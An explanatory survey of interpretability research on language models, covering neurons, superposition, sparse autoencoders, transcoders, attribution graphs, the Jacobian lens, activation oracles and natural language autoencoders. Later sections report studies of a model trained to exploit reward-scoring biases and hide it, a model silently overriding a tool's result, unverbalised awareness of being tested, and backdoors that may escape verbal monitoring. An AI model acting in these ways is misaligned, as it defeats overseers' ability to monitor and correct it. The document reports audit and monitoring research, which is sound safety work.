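a = u × g/(1 + e^(−g))

The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is its output vector, a fixed list of numbers. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation a is about 5.7. If u is −2, a is −5.7, and the neuron adds the same vector with its sign reversed. If g is −3, a is close to 0 in both cases. A neuron can therefore be strongly active, or "fire", with either a positive or a negative activation, and researchers often study these two poles separately.

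### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, from an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect what the network does with each concept. A list of texts that activate the neuron is not enough to establish this effect.

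The leading explanation has been superposition. On this view, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the directions of all the features present. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the feature's corresponding number, adds the products and sets a negative result to zero.

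| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are correct when one feature is present, but when two are present, both come out at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the result is the same as if none were. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since the first neuron's activation depends on all three features and the second's on B and C. A network with more neurons can fit many almost perpendicular directions, which interfere less. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that Anthropic trained to remember 400 features with 30 neurons.

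Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Superposition may also be more common in some parts of a network than in others. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She argues that overlapping features would cause too much interference among MLP neurons, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She bases this argument partly on toy models. She also points out that a method for splitting a trained model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

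### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It applies sparse coding to a network's activations, but it does not search for the best coefficients for each example. An encoder calculates them in one step:

z = R(Eh + b)

Here h is the list of activations from one part of the network, and R turns negative numbers into zero. The list z is longer than h, often by a factor of four to eight. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a learned direction of length 1, and the matching entry of z is the strength of that direction. Gradient descent adjusts E, b, D and c to minimise:

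loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in z, so most entries of z are zero for any given input. For the three features in the example, E and D could both contain the directions A, B and C. The activations (1, 0) would then give z = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder would return (1, 0).

The penalty also shrinks the estimated strengths. If a single feature has a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimated strength is 0.9. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of z.

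By mid-2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights and extracted millions of directions. Many of these respond to a narrower range of text than individual neurons do, and altering some of them changes the model's behaviour as expected. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they held its activation at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

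However, the learned directions are not a reliable list of what a network represents. A larger autoencoder may split one direction into several. A direction for "bank" might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is useful, or into detectors for particular words, which may not be. In absorption, a specific direction takes over part of a general one's role. For example, a direction for "starts with S" may fail to respond to the word "short" because a direction for "short" responds instead.

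Absorption lowers the loss. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular, and the activations for the word "short" contain both at a strength of 1. Using both directions adds 2λ to the loss. A single direction halfway between the two reconstructs the same activations at a strength of 1.41 and adds only 1.41λ. Anyone using the "starts with S" direction to find words starting with S would then miss "short".

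The results also depend on the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an autoencoder on the same data with a different seed often reproduces fewer than half of its directions. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the directions may hardly ever activate.

One alternative is a transcoder, which has the same structure as an autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation rather than only describing a state. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared the two on a small language model with known units. They trained the model on children's stories and let only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer contribute at any position. Descriptions of these neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary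 network that modelled the text equally well and 50% for guessing.

They then gave a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder the correct number of units and the correct number active at a time. On average, the closest transcoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a neuron's true output vector, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder. A perfect match would be 1, so even the transcoder recovered the true units only roughly.

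### What makes a neuron fire

Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting texts that activate it and looking for what they have in common. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, one language model described another's neurons this way, then predicted their activations from the descriptions. By the project's most lenient measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reached a very different conclusion. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on a fixed scale, because the models,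 tools and standards differ. The first figure counts descriptions that passed an automatic test, while the second depends on judging whether a neuron's uses belong together.

Cammarata explains most of the apparent exceptions by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to related patterns, then to patterns related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Other exceptions come from the tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated uses, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

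He also disputes the original evidence from image classifiers. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, a network that early interpretability researchers studied closely, were easy to interpret. After architectural changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

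Another result from the *Sparse Transformer* experiments seems to conflict with this, but it shows only that compression can produce superposition, not that ordinary training does. The researchers compressed a sparse MLP into an ordinary dense one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. The dense network had to imitate units that had already formed, whereas a small network trained from scratch can learn broader categories from the start.

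The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. The "iy" neuron may count as having one job if its development is traced through training, but two, a pair of letters and home repairs, if only its final uses are read. The figure also changes with how many weak activations the count includes, which for the *Titanic* neuron include other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges all this and treats the number as a rough guide. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more.

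That question is easier to test than the percentage. If a neuron's uses develop from one another, people who know some of them should guess the rest more accurately than if the uses were packed together arbitrarily. The test would also need random directions or random networks as controls, because people can find a theme in almost any list.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) supports part of Cammarata's case but also shows its limits. The paper measures how well a judge could tell which unit a piece of text had activated. For the strongest activations, neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features. When the sample covered the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores. So a neuron may have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly.

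Goodfire's companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions by prediction. AI agents experimented on neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a description of each. There were three tests:

- A judge with only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text.
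- The researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that such a replacement could undo.
- The judge wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, even a loose description like "American places" would rule out most random text. The second is harder because the simulated activations must be right at each token, but it covers only the range where neurons are easiest to describe.

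The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that an explanation should predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations and tell us more than reading the prompt would. The post recommends testing neurons on new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on tokens that trigger odd behaviour, and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It reports no experiments of its own, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the descriptions fail on such text. The concern has some precedent, since a 2021 study found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset.

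### What a neuron contributes

A neuron can fire in unrelated contexts and still do the same thing in each. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

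To find out what a neuron contributes, Shone and Dunlap translated its output vector into words with the Jacobian lens, a method for reading the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving neuron outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

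The 1% is good evidence that contributions are simpler than the lists of activating texts suggest, although the lens describes a vector in words and so may miss contributions with no obvious verbal meaning. The 1% is not a count of polysemantic neurons in the usual sense, because the "John" neuron would pass this test even though its inputs look unrelated.

For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

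Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of the transcoders' features were copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In later layers of Gemma 3, these copies accounted for between 58% and 83% of all feature activity, depending on the model's size. Early layers had few copies.

The copies were also the most reproducible part of the transcoders. In one comparison, two transcoders with about 256,000 features each, trained from different seeds, shared only 20,400 features, and 12,600 of those were copies of neurons. Two transcoders with a million features each shared only 22,000. The copies alone matched the MLP's response to small changes in its input as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the other features reached only about 0.05. Much of what a transcoder adds to the neurons may therefore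 come from its own training. This conclusion is weaker for another common type of transcoder, in which a substantial number of features that were not copies also recurred across seeds.

Some concepts seem to need more than one neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself, while single neurons did so for almost none. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, none of which represented red alone. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did respond specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such combinations.

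Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose single neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

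### Whether the labels add up

Even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation of one prediction might need too many neurons. Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons matter at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

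inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended this test to 23 models. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number per token, counted across all layers, still rose:

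| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The original test also left intact the Qwen model's shared expert, which runs on every token. Counting its neurons raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, although a better way of ranking neurons reduces this to 12% for the same loss.

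The router can also make neurons look cleaner. If it sends only certain kinds of token to an expert, the expert's neurons will seem selective regardless of what they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the router's choice depends much less on the token.

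These results are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function, since 286,000 neurons could each have a clear label, but they count against the idea that clear labels make a model easy to understand. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

A single, narrow behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons control whether a verb agrees with its subject. In the model trained on children's stories, 11 neurons were enough to complete "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". Some responded to individual words, some responded to hunger, and later ones made "eat" more likely. When the researchers forced a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as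 "spin" became more likely. Here the labels together give a readable account of the behaviour, but the model is small and its designers built it to be interpretable.

Shone and Dunlap found that changing a few neurons in an ordinary model is usually not enough to make it misstate a fact. Most of the neurons involved represent related concepts, so their labels are informative, but no single neuron stores the fact.

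Nikankin and colleagues could use simple rules to label most of the neurons important for arithmetic, but researchers still disagree about whether these neurons apply the rules independently or carry out a single procedure. The labels don't settle this because they describe when each neuron fires or what it promotes, not how the neurons work together.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into interpretable components and describe how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months, including methods that describe a model's activity at levels other than its individual parts.

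## Tracing and translating the internal activity of large models

Labels for neurons and features describe a model's parts one at a time. Explaining the model's answer to a particular prompt also requires knowing how those parts interacted. Researchers can trace how each part influenced later ones, or translate whole activations into words without dividing the computation into parts.

### Attribution graphs

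In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out how to build an attribution graph, the kind of diagram that revealed two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Train a transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs, and put its features in their place. This gives a "replacement model" with parts that are easier to read.
2. Run both models on the prompt. Copy the original's attention patterns, which fix how much each position draws on earlier ones, and add an error term wherever the replacement model's activations differ from the original's.
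3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer.
4. Prune the features that contribute little to the answer.
5. Change the remaining features in the original model, and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The third step is simple because, once the attention patterns are fixed, the input to a feature is a sum:

input to feature t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + error

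Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, although the word "Texas" was not in the prompt. Other features responded to the word "capital" and promoted the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together promoted "Austin".

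As an example with invented numbers, suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", so it contributes 3 to that feature's input. If a capital feature contributes 1 and the error terms contribute another 1, the graph accounts for four fifths of the input.

The researchers then replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model doesn't depend on that step alone.

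The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and even then the graphs covered only a small part of the mechanisms involved. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the largest replacement model, run without error terms, chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. On the rest, the graph can end in the original model's token only because the error terms supply what the features lack.

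Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. In July 2025 Anthropic published a way to add this explanation to the graphs, along with a toy model of how transcoders can be unfaithful. A transcoder may produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's, so researchers have to run the final tests in the original model.

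### The Jacobian lens

A transformer produces its next token by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies W to earlier layers as if the model had stopped there. It works poorly on layers far from the last one because they represent the same things in different directions than the last layer does.

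The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating what the later layers would do. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the residual stream h at position t would alter the final residual stream at that position and every later one t′, and average the results:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

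The average covers all pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. The derivative on a single prompt would partly reflect how the model was using a concept in that prompt. Averaging keeps the general tendency of an activation to make the model produce a word, now or later. The lens then scores each token by WJh, apart from a rescaling step, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers. In the final layer, the first is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "ant", and the later layers swap the two numbers on average. J is then [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. Multiplying an activation of (0.2, 0.9) by J gives (0.9, 0.2), so the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first. The logit lens doesn't account for the swap, so it ranks "ant" first.

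In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, the expected new answer ranked first after such swaps in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

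Swapping the "spider" direction took effect earlier than swapping "8", by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A harder test applied one swap to many questions. Exchanging France for China, for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers differently, or its representations of them don't correspond to the words for them.

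The researchers also built a representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied that step. They split this representation into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, against 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from influencing the lens directions in later layers, its success rate fell to 6%. So the lens finds a small part of the activity that has a large effect on the answers to this kind of question.

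The lens has several limits. Each direction corresponds to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate. The lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and some in later layers make no sense. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, suggests that the lens and its successors could become a standard tool for auditors after some improvement, but adds that it would not be surprising if the lens failed to help in any given investigation.

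*J-Lens*, a small replication on GPT-2, reported less favourable results than the original work. The Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token in all 11 layers tested. However, the replication used at most 150 sequences and a model from 2019, whereas the original work used large modern models. It is unclear whether small models are organised the same way.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced a refinement in October 2026 called the J++ lens. The original average gives every position equal weight, including positions whose derivatives are mostly noise. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster and combines them:

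J = Σ_c w_c J_c

The weights w_c are learned, and in practice they mostly discard the clusters that give poor lists. The new lens also filters out spurious words and calculates derivatives with a change taken from *R-Lens*, where the change made early layers more readable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the new lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. Their short announcement gives no scores, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates as preliminary.

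### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It receives an activation in place of an ordinary token, together with a question such as whether the text was positive in tone. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used training examples with known answers. By the count in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, there were about a million:

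| Task | Examples |
|---|---|
| Answer a question about the text | 60,000 |
| Recover the instructions given to the model | 300,000 |
| Identify words before or after a position | 600,000 |

The last task needs no human labelling because the text supplies the answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on four tasks outside their training, including finding goals or secrets that further training had put into a model. On all four tasks, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's internals, and on three they did better than every other method.

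An oracle's correct answer may reveal little about the model under study. The oracle could recover the text from the activation and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion, or it could answer from its own general knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found signs of both. When a logic puzzle lacked a key fact, an oracle could not identify what was confusing the model. It did better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but its correct answers seemed mostly to repeat nearby keywords. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered mostly from its own knowledge. Oracles had some success on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting altered activations before the alteration affected the text.

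One check is to ask the same question without the activation. If the oracle still answers correctly, it did not need the activation. Another check is to choose questions that cannot be answered from the text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* applies similar principles to the training data and reports modest but significant reductions in invented and vague answers.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. One oracle, asked to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, confidently produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Training on only one narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse.

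### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs somebody to think of the right question. The main subject of the same paper is a method that doesn't. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training reduces the average squared difference between them, and the score is the share of variance explained:

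score = 1 − average |h − ĥ|² / average |h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for texts from which the reconstructor could recover the activation, and the scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The texts also became more informative on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

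The method helped to diagnose why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the texts mentioned Russian long before the model switched to it, and before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

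In another case, the model had to do a sum with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Translations of its internal activity suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. The researchers tested this hypothesis with an attribution graph, which supported it. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" from before the tool call outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

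The most demanding test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the automatic scoring of its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. It could do this with the autoencoder without searching the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The layer mattered, because autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scoring system behind them. The Jacobian lens also gave a clue about a model with this hidden aim, because "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even on unrelated prompts, and never appeared for a normal model.

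### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The autoencoder's training rewards texts that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the texts became garbled while the score kept rising.

The two models could therefore develop a private code. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information doesn't depend on exact wording or order. This makes a private code unlikely, but it doesn't show that the statements are correct, because a paraphrase of a false statement is also false.

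The texts contain many false statements about the prompt, and further training did not reduce them. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage never mentions. Such errors can persist because a false detail that conveys the right theme lowers the score only slightly. For example, if an activation has a component of 1 for Korean history and 0 for a certain king, a text that wrongly names the king might lead the reconstructor to produce 0.9 and 0.3. The squared error is then 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so the score is about 0.9 if the mean activation is zero and other activations are about as long.

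In the experiments, statements about themes were more often true than specific details, and deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false statements on a related theme worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones, so the reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether any single statement is true. Repetition is a more useful guide in practice, since statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

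These checks compare the texts with the prompt, so they cannot verify statements about the model's internal reasoning. One alternative is to edit the text and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme for "grab it", the text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

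This edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, which avoided that problem, the researchers prompted the model for an odd number but indicated that it would be rewarded for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and applied the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. This is better evidence that the words have their usual meaning, though the behaviour was fragile and did not reliably recur through Anthropic's public interface.

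Another approach changes the situation and checks whether the texts change as expected. The researchers searched the texts for statements that Opus 4.6 was being tested, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript. They found such statements for 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 real tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its own output. Making the prompts more realistic reduced the rate or left it unchanged. These results support comparisons between situations, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. On the one test where the model often mentioned being tested, such statements appeared less often in the texts than in its output.

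### What words may leave out

Some internal computations may have no faithful description in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to put the trigger into words even if other methods can detect it, and a verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model could have the same limitation. Its texts also describe what an activation contains at one point, not the algorithm that produced it or the geometry of the representation. A reader could learn from a text that a number is 36, but not that the model places numbers on a helix.

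The Jacobian lens experiments offer direct evidence that some processing does not use the word representations that the lens detects. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, which requires some record of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Information can therefore guide behaviour in a form the lens does not detect, and appear in the lens only when a task requires it.

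By the paper's reasoning, a harmful habit might also bypass the lens if training had reinforced it enough. It might still be possible to describe such a habit, because the lens covers only concepts with single-token names and a more expressive method might find words for it. Researchers can test this by planting a known backdoor and comparing translation methods with probes or sparse autoencoders, which need no verbal report from the model. Agreement would raise confidence in the translation, while a trigger that only the other methods found would show what it misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this problem has not held back their audits so far, but an audit can't reveal how often it missed something nobody knew about.

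Computation also limits coverage. Writing up to 500 tokens about every activation is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it can cover far more text, but in much less detail.

### The laboratories' changes of aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the new aim as working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team measures its progress on testable stand-ins for those problems, called proxy tasks. It starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and develops new ones only after these have failed.

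In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he was influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests. That work could affect how people interpret the results of such tests, even though it doesn't explain the whole model. Nanda already doubted the older goal. In the introduction to an interview, Wiblin reported that Nanda thought its most ambitious version was probably dead, because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

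Anthropic's team announced its own shift towards nearer-term safety work a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving feasible. According to the update, translation tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

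Critics of the pragmatic approach object to how it measures success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods take more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals, yet have to beat them on the same tasks. This favours work that scores well, which may not be the work that adds most to understanding. The essay holds that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement and the statement may be invented. The criticism about tracing is correct. The criticism about invention does not account for the results with the faulty training data and the hidden aim, where the texts led to conclusions that researchers could check in other ways.

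A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them, so a rule that favours foreseeable benefits might have excluded their work. The argument supports keeping some research open-ended, but many theories with no foreseeable use never turn out to be useful, so it cannot show that complete accounts of language models are achievable. The DeepMind team also allows curiosity-driven projects, provided that researchers limit the time they spend and validate the results on a proxy task.

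A stronger reason to continue tracing mechanisms is that translation tools are hardest to trust in unfamiliar situations, where a false statement may be difficult to recognise and no proxy task may exist. For small networks, researchers have used a detailed account of the mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy over every possible input. A list of words or a fluent description does not provide such a guarantee. However, nobody has produced such a guarantee for a large language model by any method, and the errors that weakened the proofs for small networks would accumulate over many more layers.
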